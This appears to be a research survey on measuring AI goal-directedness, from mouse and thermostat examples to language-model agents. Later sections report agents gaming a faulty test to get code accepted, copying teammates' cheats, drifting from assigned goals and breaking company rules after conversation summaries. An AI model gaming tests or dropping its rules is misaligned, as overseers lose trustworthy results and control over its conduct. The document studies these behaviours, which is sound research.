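Suppose the mouse keeps the same policy, but an experimenter moves the cheese to the other side as soon as the mouse sets off, whichever way it goes. The mouse now gets the cheese only by heading away from it. The best prediction uses $\beta = -\ln 2$, which describes a mouse that tends to take the worse action. This prediction fits as well as the earlier one did, so the mouse's MEG is still 0.19.

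MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG scores a policy that reliably fails at a goal like one that reliably succeeds, since neither result looks like an accident. They mention a signed version that makes the score negative if the policy does worse than random, which gives the mouse a score of −0.19.

Now suppose the experimenter gives the mouse the cheese no matter what the mouse does. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so MEG's only prediction is random movement, and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

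| What happens when the mouse heads for the cheese | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|
| It gets the cheese | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| It usually gets the cheese but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| It misses the cheese, which moves to the other side | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| It gets the cheese, as it would have anyway | 0 | 0 |

MEG therefore depends on the environment and the utility function as well as the policy, although the row about slipping shows that not every change in the environment affects it. On a slippery floor the mouse has less to gain from choosing well, but a larger $\beta$ makes up for this.

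The thermostat's signed score changes in a similar way. For the goal of keeping the room at 2 or 3, its rule gets the highest possible score with a heater, the lowest possible with a cooler, and 0 in a room whose temperature never changes. With a cooler, the rule gets the highest score for the goal of keeping the room at 1 or 4. Signed MEG therefore supports only one of the two descriptions of the rewired thermostat, that it wants extreme temperatures.

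MEG can do so only because it doesn't account for false beliefs. It predicts what a system with a given goal would do in its actual environment, even if the system might believe it is in a different one. Most people would say that the mouse whose cheese keeps moving still wants the cheese, at least until it has had a chance to notice the trick, but a score of −0.19 suggests that the mouse is avoiding the cheese.

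### A windy walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it meant to go. It gets 10 points when it is on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

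"Measuring Goal-Directedness" compared policies that took a random action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and the best action otherwise. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with respect to a specified goal fell from 2.4 for the least random policy to 0.008 for the most random. The paper also calculated MEG without specifying the goal, using a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted each policy, and that score fell from 26.1 to about 0.09.

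In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four, and measured an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly falls as the goal gets larger, though it rises a little at the end. All four policies are optimal, but more policies do well when the goal is large. Doing well is then weaker evidence that a policy is directed at the goal, just as hitting a barn door with a dart is weaker evidence of aiming than hitting a coin.

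The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the rest. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the true one does. The measure may therefore score a narrower goal higher than the one the designers wrote. This seems reasonable, since the extra squares make little difference to the agent's behavior. With one goal square, the search found no goal that scored as high as the true one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

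The drop from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one that acts randomly a tenth of the time looks too steep. The likely reason is that MEG models agents as making minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, whereas these policies were as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, MEG also relies on an assumption about how agents make mistakes.

### What the tester has to choose

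MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate MEG just by watching a system, because the tester also has to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would achieve. This is easy in a small grid but may be impractical in a much larger environment.

The tester must also choose which variables the goal could be about. If a system strongly pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. If the variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore reveal little. McGregor and colleagues' theorem creates the same difficulty. With MEG, the tester can avoid this by leaving the actions out.

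The last problem is that MEG covers only the situations a policy actually gets into. Suppose two mice would behave identically in every room of a house except the hall, where one turns left and the other turns right. In the room on the left, either mouse would run straight for cheese, and in the room on the right, either would wander. The first mouse gets a high score and the second a score near 0, though their policies differ in only one step. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores. They suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might still predict behavior after the environment changes, and leave this for later work.

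### Agent or device

An older test compares two ways to explain the same behavior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues in an environment. They treat the two descriptions as equally likely at first, then use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{device})}.$$

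In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds only to its own last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and usually takes the shortest route. The table gives the surprise for each description, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's moves. The better description is the one with less surprise.

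| What the triangle does | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is roughly 900 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The triangle that takes a long detour also counts as an agent, because its balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would lead the triangle to it.

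In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns before reaching it and goes to another. If the observer assumes that agents can change their minds, the agent description has a surprise of 30.3, lower than the device description's 64.5, so the triangle counts as an agent. If the observer assumes that agents must keep one goal throughout, the agent description's surprise is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. The triangle's moves are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions about agents.

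The test can be run on one stretch of behavior rather than the whole policy, but it also needs a model of the environment, a list of possible goals, a set of possible devices, and starting probabilities for the goals and devices. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result subjective. They place the thermostat on the borderline, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. They see more reason to call AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that proposes moves, an agent. It plays well without any search, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

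Other measures also need information beyond the policy. Xu and Rivera's ratio depends on the environment and reward functions they use to generate policies, and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* requires an estimate of the model's capabilities.

### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the test of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system does. The test might therefore count a rock as an agent if it happens to fit a pipe exactly, because that is the best possible shape for blocking the pipe. The paper would also ask what the rock would do if the pipe were wider. The rock would stay the same size, so the paper concludes that it isn't an agent. By contrast, a company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

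Their criterion is that agents would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with another mouse, which can go left or right on ice and ends up where it meant to go three quarters of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If an experimenter moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and gave the mouse enough trials to find out, a mouse that wants cheese would start going left.

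This procedure can also separate what the mouse wants from what it needs along the way. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, but only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, a mouse that wants only cheese stops adapting to changes in the ice. MEG is less able to make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect a result only through an intermediate step, its MEG score for that step is at least as high as its score for the result.

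Kenton and colleagues apply their criterion to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps following its old rule, so by their account it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the training process is an agent, but in general the resulting policy is not.

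They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Hubinger and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the same facts, because they think the programmers' objective has no effect once training ends. The two views are compatible if they answer different questions. The process explains why the thermostat's rule suits heaters, but the rule alone determines what the thermostat does when someone connects a cooler. It will cool a room that is already too cold, even though the designers would have adapted the rule. The rule therefore matters more for predicting a system that is already in use.

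Whether the policy alone shows that a system would adapt depends on how "policy" is defined. If a policy maps only the current reading to an action, a system that adapts gets a new policy. But a policy defined over everything the system has sensed so far can already include the adaptation. For example, a more sophisticated thermostat might detect that the room got colder each time it switched on, and then reverse its rule. Its policy over full histories would not change. A tester could therefore determine from that policy whether the system would adapt, but would still have to know which histories would show that the heater had become a cooler.

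Kenton and colleagues' method also needs a good deal of other information. The tester has to choose the variables, be able to change how each one responds to the others, and make sure that any agent can learn of the changes. Its guarantee of a correct answer assumes that agents always respond in the best way.

The choice of variables can change which thing counts as the decision. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. If the model includes all three, the procedure identifies the blueprint as a decision that aims at correct readings. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeler leaves out the readings, the blueprint aims at the thermometer. Kenton and colleagues call these results frame-dependent and consider them all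 reasonable. MacDermott and colleagues criticize a related choice, because the procedure finds an agent only if the modeler has marked some variables as describing how others work, and the procedure includes no rule for when to do that.

### Cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several counterexamples to MEG. In the simplest, a mouse is in a grid without any cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other. They argue that, without further qualification, the definition would make any agent goal-directed toward everything it cannot influence.

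MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so all behavior is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But the behaviors are equal only in that they all score 0, and a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal. The example therefore doesn't show that MEG attributes goals to all behavior.

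But the example does show that MEG can miss them. A hungry mouse might search an empty grid corner by corner, and most people would say it was looking for cheese. Its score for getting cheese is still 0, because nothing it does there could get it any. To find the mouse's goal, a tester would have to put the mouse in a grid where its search could succeed.

Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. They think that whether MEG counts this mouse as collecting black holes depends on how someone sets up the model. If the mouse's move counts as affecting the outcome, since it leads to a different position on the way, the proof about goals that a policy can't affect doesn't apply directly. But the counterexample still seems to fail, because the definition of MEG gives 0 here too. Every policy has the same expected utility, which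 leaves random movement as the only prediction. The score would change if the utility function also rewarded falling in quickly, for example, but that would be a different goal.

The example of the two racing mice is harder to answer. The mice watch each other and move at the same time, so each one's decision depends on the other's. This creates a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

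The tester can remove the loop if each mouse reacts only to what the other did a moment earlier. A tester who knows the second mouse's policy can then treat that mouse as part of the first one's environment. Suppose the first mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. If the second always wanders off, the first scores 0.19. If the second always grabs the cheese immediately, the first mouse's actions make no difference, so it scores 0. MEG is therefore still meaningful in this example, but a tester who knows nothing about the second mouse can't calculate the first one's score.

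Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG doesn't measure a goal that belongs to the policy alone. But their broader conclusion, that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, doesn't follow from these examples. Anyone who uses the same environment and utility function will get 0.19 for the mouse.

### Testing across a range of environments

Very different goals can produce the same behavior in a single environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show how to narrow down the possible goals by observing the agent in several chosen environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also place a smaller value on square *y*, which lies along some of the paths. Its behavior in a maze with different walls shows that it does value *y*. Its behavior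 in another maze shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

Very few experiments are provably enough to estimate how much an agent values each square, if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other square in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the agent's favorite square. With 100 squares, finding the favorite takes seven experiments, and finding the least favorite takes about seven more. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either its favorite or its least favorite square. Adjusting the odds seven times gives the value of every square to within about 1 percent.

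Even then, the experimenter can't learn the units of the agent's rewards, which don't matter, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and behaves this way by chance. Real experimenters also have less control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze where the best square was worth 10. With one maze, the best method they tried still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies how to choose a sequence of environments for observing an expert.

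Their method assumes that the agent has one set of rewards and acts optimally for it in every environment. The thermostat shows how this assumption can fail. With a heater, its rule makes the room alternate between 2 and 3, though it could have kept the room at 1 or 4. With a cooler, the same rule keeps the room at 1 or 4, though the thermostat could have made the temperature alternate between 2 and 3. The rule is optimal in both rooms only if all four temperatures have the same reward. So if the range of environments includes both rooms, no goal explains the thermostat's behavior throughout. If it includes only heated rooms, some drafty and some well insulated, the goal of a moderate temperature can explain everything the thermostat does.

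*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions behind experiments like those of Amin and Singh, including that the agent behaves optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

Even an agent whose goal is known can be hard to predict. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works for its current patients. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Its past behavior is consistent with two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease, one of which would lead it to choose the first treatment and the other the second. On a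 scale from −1 to 1, the advantage it sees in the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent that is competent in several environments gives tighter limits on what it will do in a new one. They also prove that if nobody specifies how the new environment differs, past behavior doesn't rule out any action. So a claim that an agent will keep pursuing some goal "in new situations" is too vague to test unless the tester states which situations.

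The range also has to include cases that separate the candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger of training an agent almost entirely in environments where the intended goal and a substitute for it lead to the same behavior, then using the agent where they lead to different behavior. For example, observing an agent in a thousand mazes with red doors would not show whether it seeks doors or red things.

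A tester could use a measure like MEG to settle whether a policy has a goal. The tester would first fix one utility function and a range of environments, then check whether the signed score stays high in all of them while the scores for rival goals fall. The tester would have to leave out environments where the agent's actions don't affect the goal, since every policy scores 0 there.

For the mouse, the range might consist of the ordinary grid and the one where the experimenter moves the cheese. The original mouse scores 0.19 in the first and −0.19 in the second. A second mouse might behave identically in the ordinary grid but, in the other, notice how the experimenter moves the cheese and learn to head away from it with probability 0.8. It would then score 0.19 in both. The tester could conclude that getting cheese was a goal of the second mouse's policy and not of the first's, but only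 after building the second grid.

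## Whether an AI agent's goals stay the same when its surroundings change

The two mice behaved identically until an experimenter built a second grid, where only one of them learned to get the cheese. Researchers can test AI agents in the same way, by keeping the model fixed, varying its surroundings and checking whether one goal still predicts what it does. A language model's surroundings include the prompt, its tools, the text that accumulates during a long task and the work of other agents.

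### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example is a neural network that played the video game CoinRun. Its character starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore earned the same reward, so training did not favor either goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies competently but usually ran past the coin to the end.

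Counting the coins could easily have hidden this, because a character that runs from left to right touches many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent.

"Reach the end" could also mean either getting to the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, and kept going. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps train the component that acts, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop there, so an internal estimate of value can be a poor guide to what an agent will do.

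The goal "move right" predicts the agent's behavior in the original levels, the levels with moved coins and the levels with permeable walls. So the agent's goal seems to have stayed the same, and the new levels showed that the designers had described it wrongly.

More varied training can bring an agent's goal closer to the intended one. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

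### How hard models work at a task

Since language models can take goals from their prompts, a tester can also ask how hard a model works at the goal it received. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does this with the formula

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best result possible with the model's capabilities.

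The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block repeatedly, but a measurement is typically off by about 10 percent. If there are five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, while the two tallest make one of 17.5 centimeters. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17 centimeters and it averages 16.5, its score is $(16.5-15)/(17-15) = 0.75$.

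To estimate the figure of 17, the researchers would ask the model only to measure a block and would record its errors. They would then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

Another task is to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model must also build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines this with measuring.

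Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, were less than fully goal-directed on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

Scores varied between tasks, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. The paper suggests that goal-directedness is partly intrinsic to a model. That is reasonable, but the evidence is narrow because all four tasks involve the same kind of blocks and share several subtasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built better towers when prompted to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

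A low score can also have more than one cause. For example, developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring. The score therefore shows how fully a model pursues the stated goal, but not what other goals it might have.

### The goal square and the useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for competing goals and also examines a model's internal representations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They varied the grid from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and the walls from none to a maze. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. But reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect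 if the model were heading for the goal square rather than following a habit such as "go up and right".

In some grids, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. The goal "reach the goal square" still predicts most of what the model did, but not these detours to the key. The researchers guess that the model associates keys with progress in games.

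The best probes trained to reconstruct the map from the model's activations identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75 to 60 percent, while the model's next move became easier to decode from its activations.

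The researchers then found that, on average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were the best available on these reconstructed maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model sometimes pursued the right goal with a faulty map, though with only four possible moves, some of the agreement must be luck. About 87 percent of the moves were the best available on the real grid, slightly more than on the reconstructed one, so the probes evidently missed some of the model's information about the grid.

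It is less clear that the activations the probes read cause the moves. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Replacing them in a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes are therefore good evidence that these activations stand for the goal square, but not that they are a goal representation, which would also have to help cause the moves.

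### Holding a goal over a long run

A grid task takes a few dozen moves at most, but many agents now work for much longer. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as it works. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's text, set its goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then pushed it toward the other goal without ordering it to change. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

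*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the stock-trading tests of this kind.

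In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept making profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. Whether a model's goal stayed the same depends on how one states the goal. Qwen kept the goal "maximize profit" but not "do what the system prompt says", and GPT-5.1 did the reverse.

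Coding agents raise the same difficulty. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule and a series of 12 programming tasks, and added code comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it every time by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favored security. Assuming that the model prefers security predicts this behavior better than assuming that it aims to obey the rule. If it does prefer security, the apparent drift partly reflects a more stable preference.

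Agents can also fail at long tasks without switching to another goal. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked two commercial coding agents to collect a set number of items. The agents completed many of the tasks with 50 items but only three of nine in each condition with 100, possibly because they lost count.

### What the scaffold contributes

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two kinds of drift. In the first, the goal is still in the text the model receives, but the model no longer connects the goal with what it refers to. In the second, the goal is missing from the text. The scaffold can cause the second kind, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and scaffolds often replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

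*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow their rules after their conversation is summarized. For example, an agent might have a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, do some routine work, and then be asked to email an outside lawyer. None of the seven models broke a rule when they could see the whole conversation, but after a summary they broke the rules 30 percent of the time. An AI judge checked which summaries still contained the rule. All the violations came after summaries that had left the rule out, and the models broke it in 38 percent of those cases.

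Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of violations in 15 trials for each pair.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looks dependable when it acts on its own summaries, but much less dependable when it acts on DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summarizer matters and the acting model doesn't. The first row suggests that the acting model matters too, though 15 trials are not many.

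Summaries raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's personal data, by only 6 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the company rules exist only in the conversation, while training has built the safety norms into the model. So the agent's goals may be partly in the model's weights and partly in text that the scaffold can delete.

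Scaffolds also affect how capable a model is. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs interrupted by a software bug are counted as wrong. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone who scores goal-directedness relative to capability therefore has to measure both with the same scaffold, because otherwise a model with poor tools could appear less goal-directed than it is.

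A scaffold's average effect on test scores can also be a poor guide to its effect on a particular model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models four safety tests, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the average score. The third, which splits a question into parts and then merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with this scaffold and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Some of this may reflect the format of the test rather than the models' dispositions, because splitting a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options.

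### Agents that see one another's work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents behave when their surroundings include other agents. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of the model gpt-5.6-luna, each agent got a programming problem and some tests for its code. One test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its program passed the faulty test.

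Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each program. The results below come from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
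| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33 percent to the statement about acceptance. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read that statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and did not read it.

It is hard to find one simple goal that predicts all this. "Follow the instructions" predicts what most agents do on their own, but not what they do once they can see an accepted cheat. "Get the work accepted" explains why the sentence mattered so much. But when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, 68 percent still copied it, compared with 96 percent without the line. The record may also have increased cheating by showing agents how to do it. Among agents working alone, seeing a working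 cheat without any author's name raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. The weights were identical throughout, so the difference must have come from the text of the earlier conversation, and most of it disappeared when that text was removed.

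Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12 percent at the end where they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

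Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models. When it could see an accepted cheat, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The rule "solve the problem honestly or report the fault" predicts its behavior in every setting that Vaid tried. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general. In a different setup, described in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a teammate's cheats, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

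### One policy, many settings

On one reading, the policy accounts for all the behavior in these experiments, because it specifies how the model responds to every possible input. The other agents' code, the summaries and the emails all reached the model as text, and its weights never changed. The policy of gpt-5.6-luna therefore included a strong tendency to copy accepted cheats before the model had seen one. The model had this tendency even when it was working alone.

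De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, show how far a single fixed rule can go. They put 50 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly asked one of them to choose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. Let $m$ be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. The probability that a copy chose the first was close to

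$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own bias.

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, a slight bias toward the first opinion. In an evenly split group, a copy chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time, so the group tends to move toward that opinion, and conformity then brings it close to unanimity. But if 90 percent of the group already holds the second opinion, a copy chooses the first only about 6 percent of the time, and the second opinion keeps its majority. Two groups of identical agents can therefore settle on opposite opinions just because their initial splits differed.

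This reading is correct, and it shows that a model's behavior can change without any change in the model. But it is of little use to a tester, because nobody can observe a policy on every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token texts. A finding that a model rarely cheats applies only to the settings tested. The 7 percent that Vaid measured for agents working alone was accurate, but nobody could have predicted the 94 percent from it.

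By Dennett's standard for real patterns, a description of an agent's goal has to be shorter than the list of results it covers. "Move right" easily meets this standard for the coin agent. A defender of fixed goals could argue that gpt-5.6-luna also has one goal, though a complicated one, such as following the rules unless a teammate has successfully broken them. But one can always add such exceptions after seeing the results, and a goal that needs a new clause for every experiment fails Dennett's standard and doesn't help predict the next result.

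### Choosing what to evaluate

Evaluators have to decide what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, Chen's summaries are part of its environment, and the agent obeys every rule it can see. If the agent is the model with its scaffold, the same experiment shows that the agent forgets rules. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company that deploys the agent needs the second, because its customers will deal with the model and the scaffold together. The company then has reason to repeat the tests when the summarizer changes, even if the model stays the same.

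Testing the model alone is still worthwhile because developers use one model in thousands of products, and a tendency that appears with many prompts and scaffolds will probably appear in the next product too. The relatively stable ranking in the block tasks is modest evidence that such tendencies exist. But anyone who attributes a goal to the model itself should vary the scaffold, as Gringras did, and report which settings the claim covers.

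When agents read one another's work, tests of single agents aren't enough, though a larger test doesn't always need a network of 256 agents. Vaid got the largest effects by showing one agent a record that already contained a cheat, which takes little more work than an ordinary test. But a planted record can't show how often the first cheat arises, how quickly a warning reaches the other agents, or whether a group will get stuck in a state that its members wouldn't choose from an even start. For those questions, the right test is of the whole group, arranged as people will actually use it.
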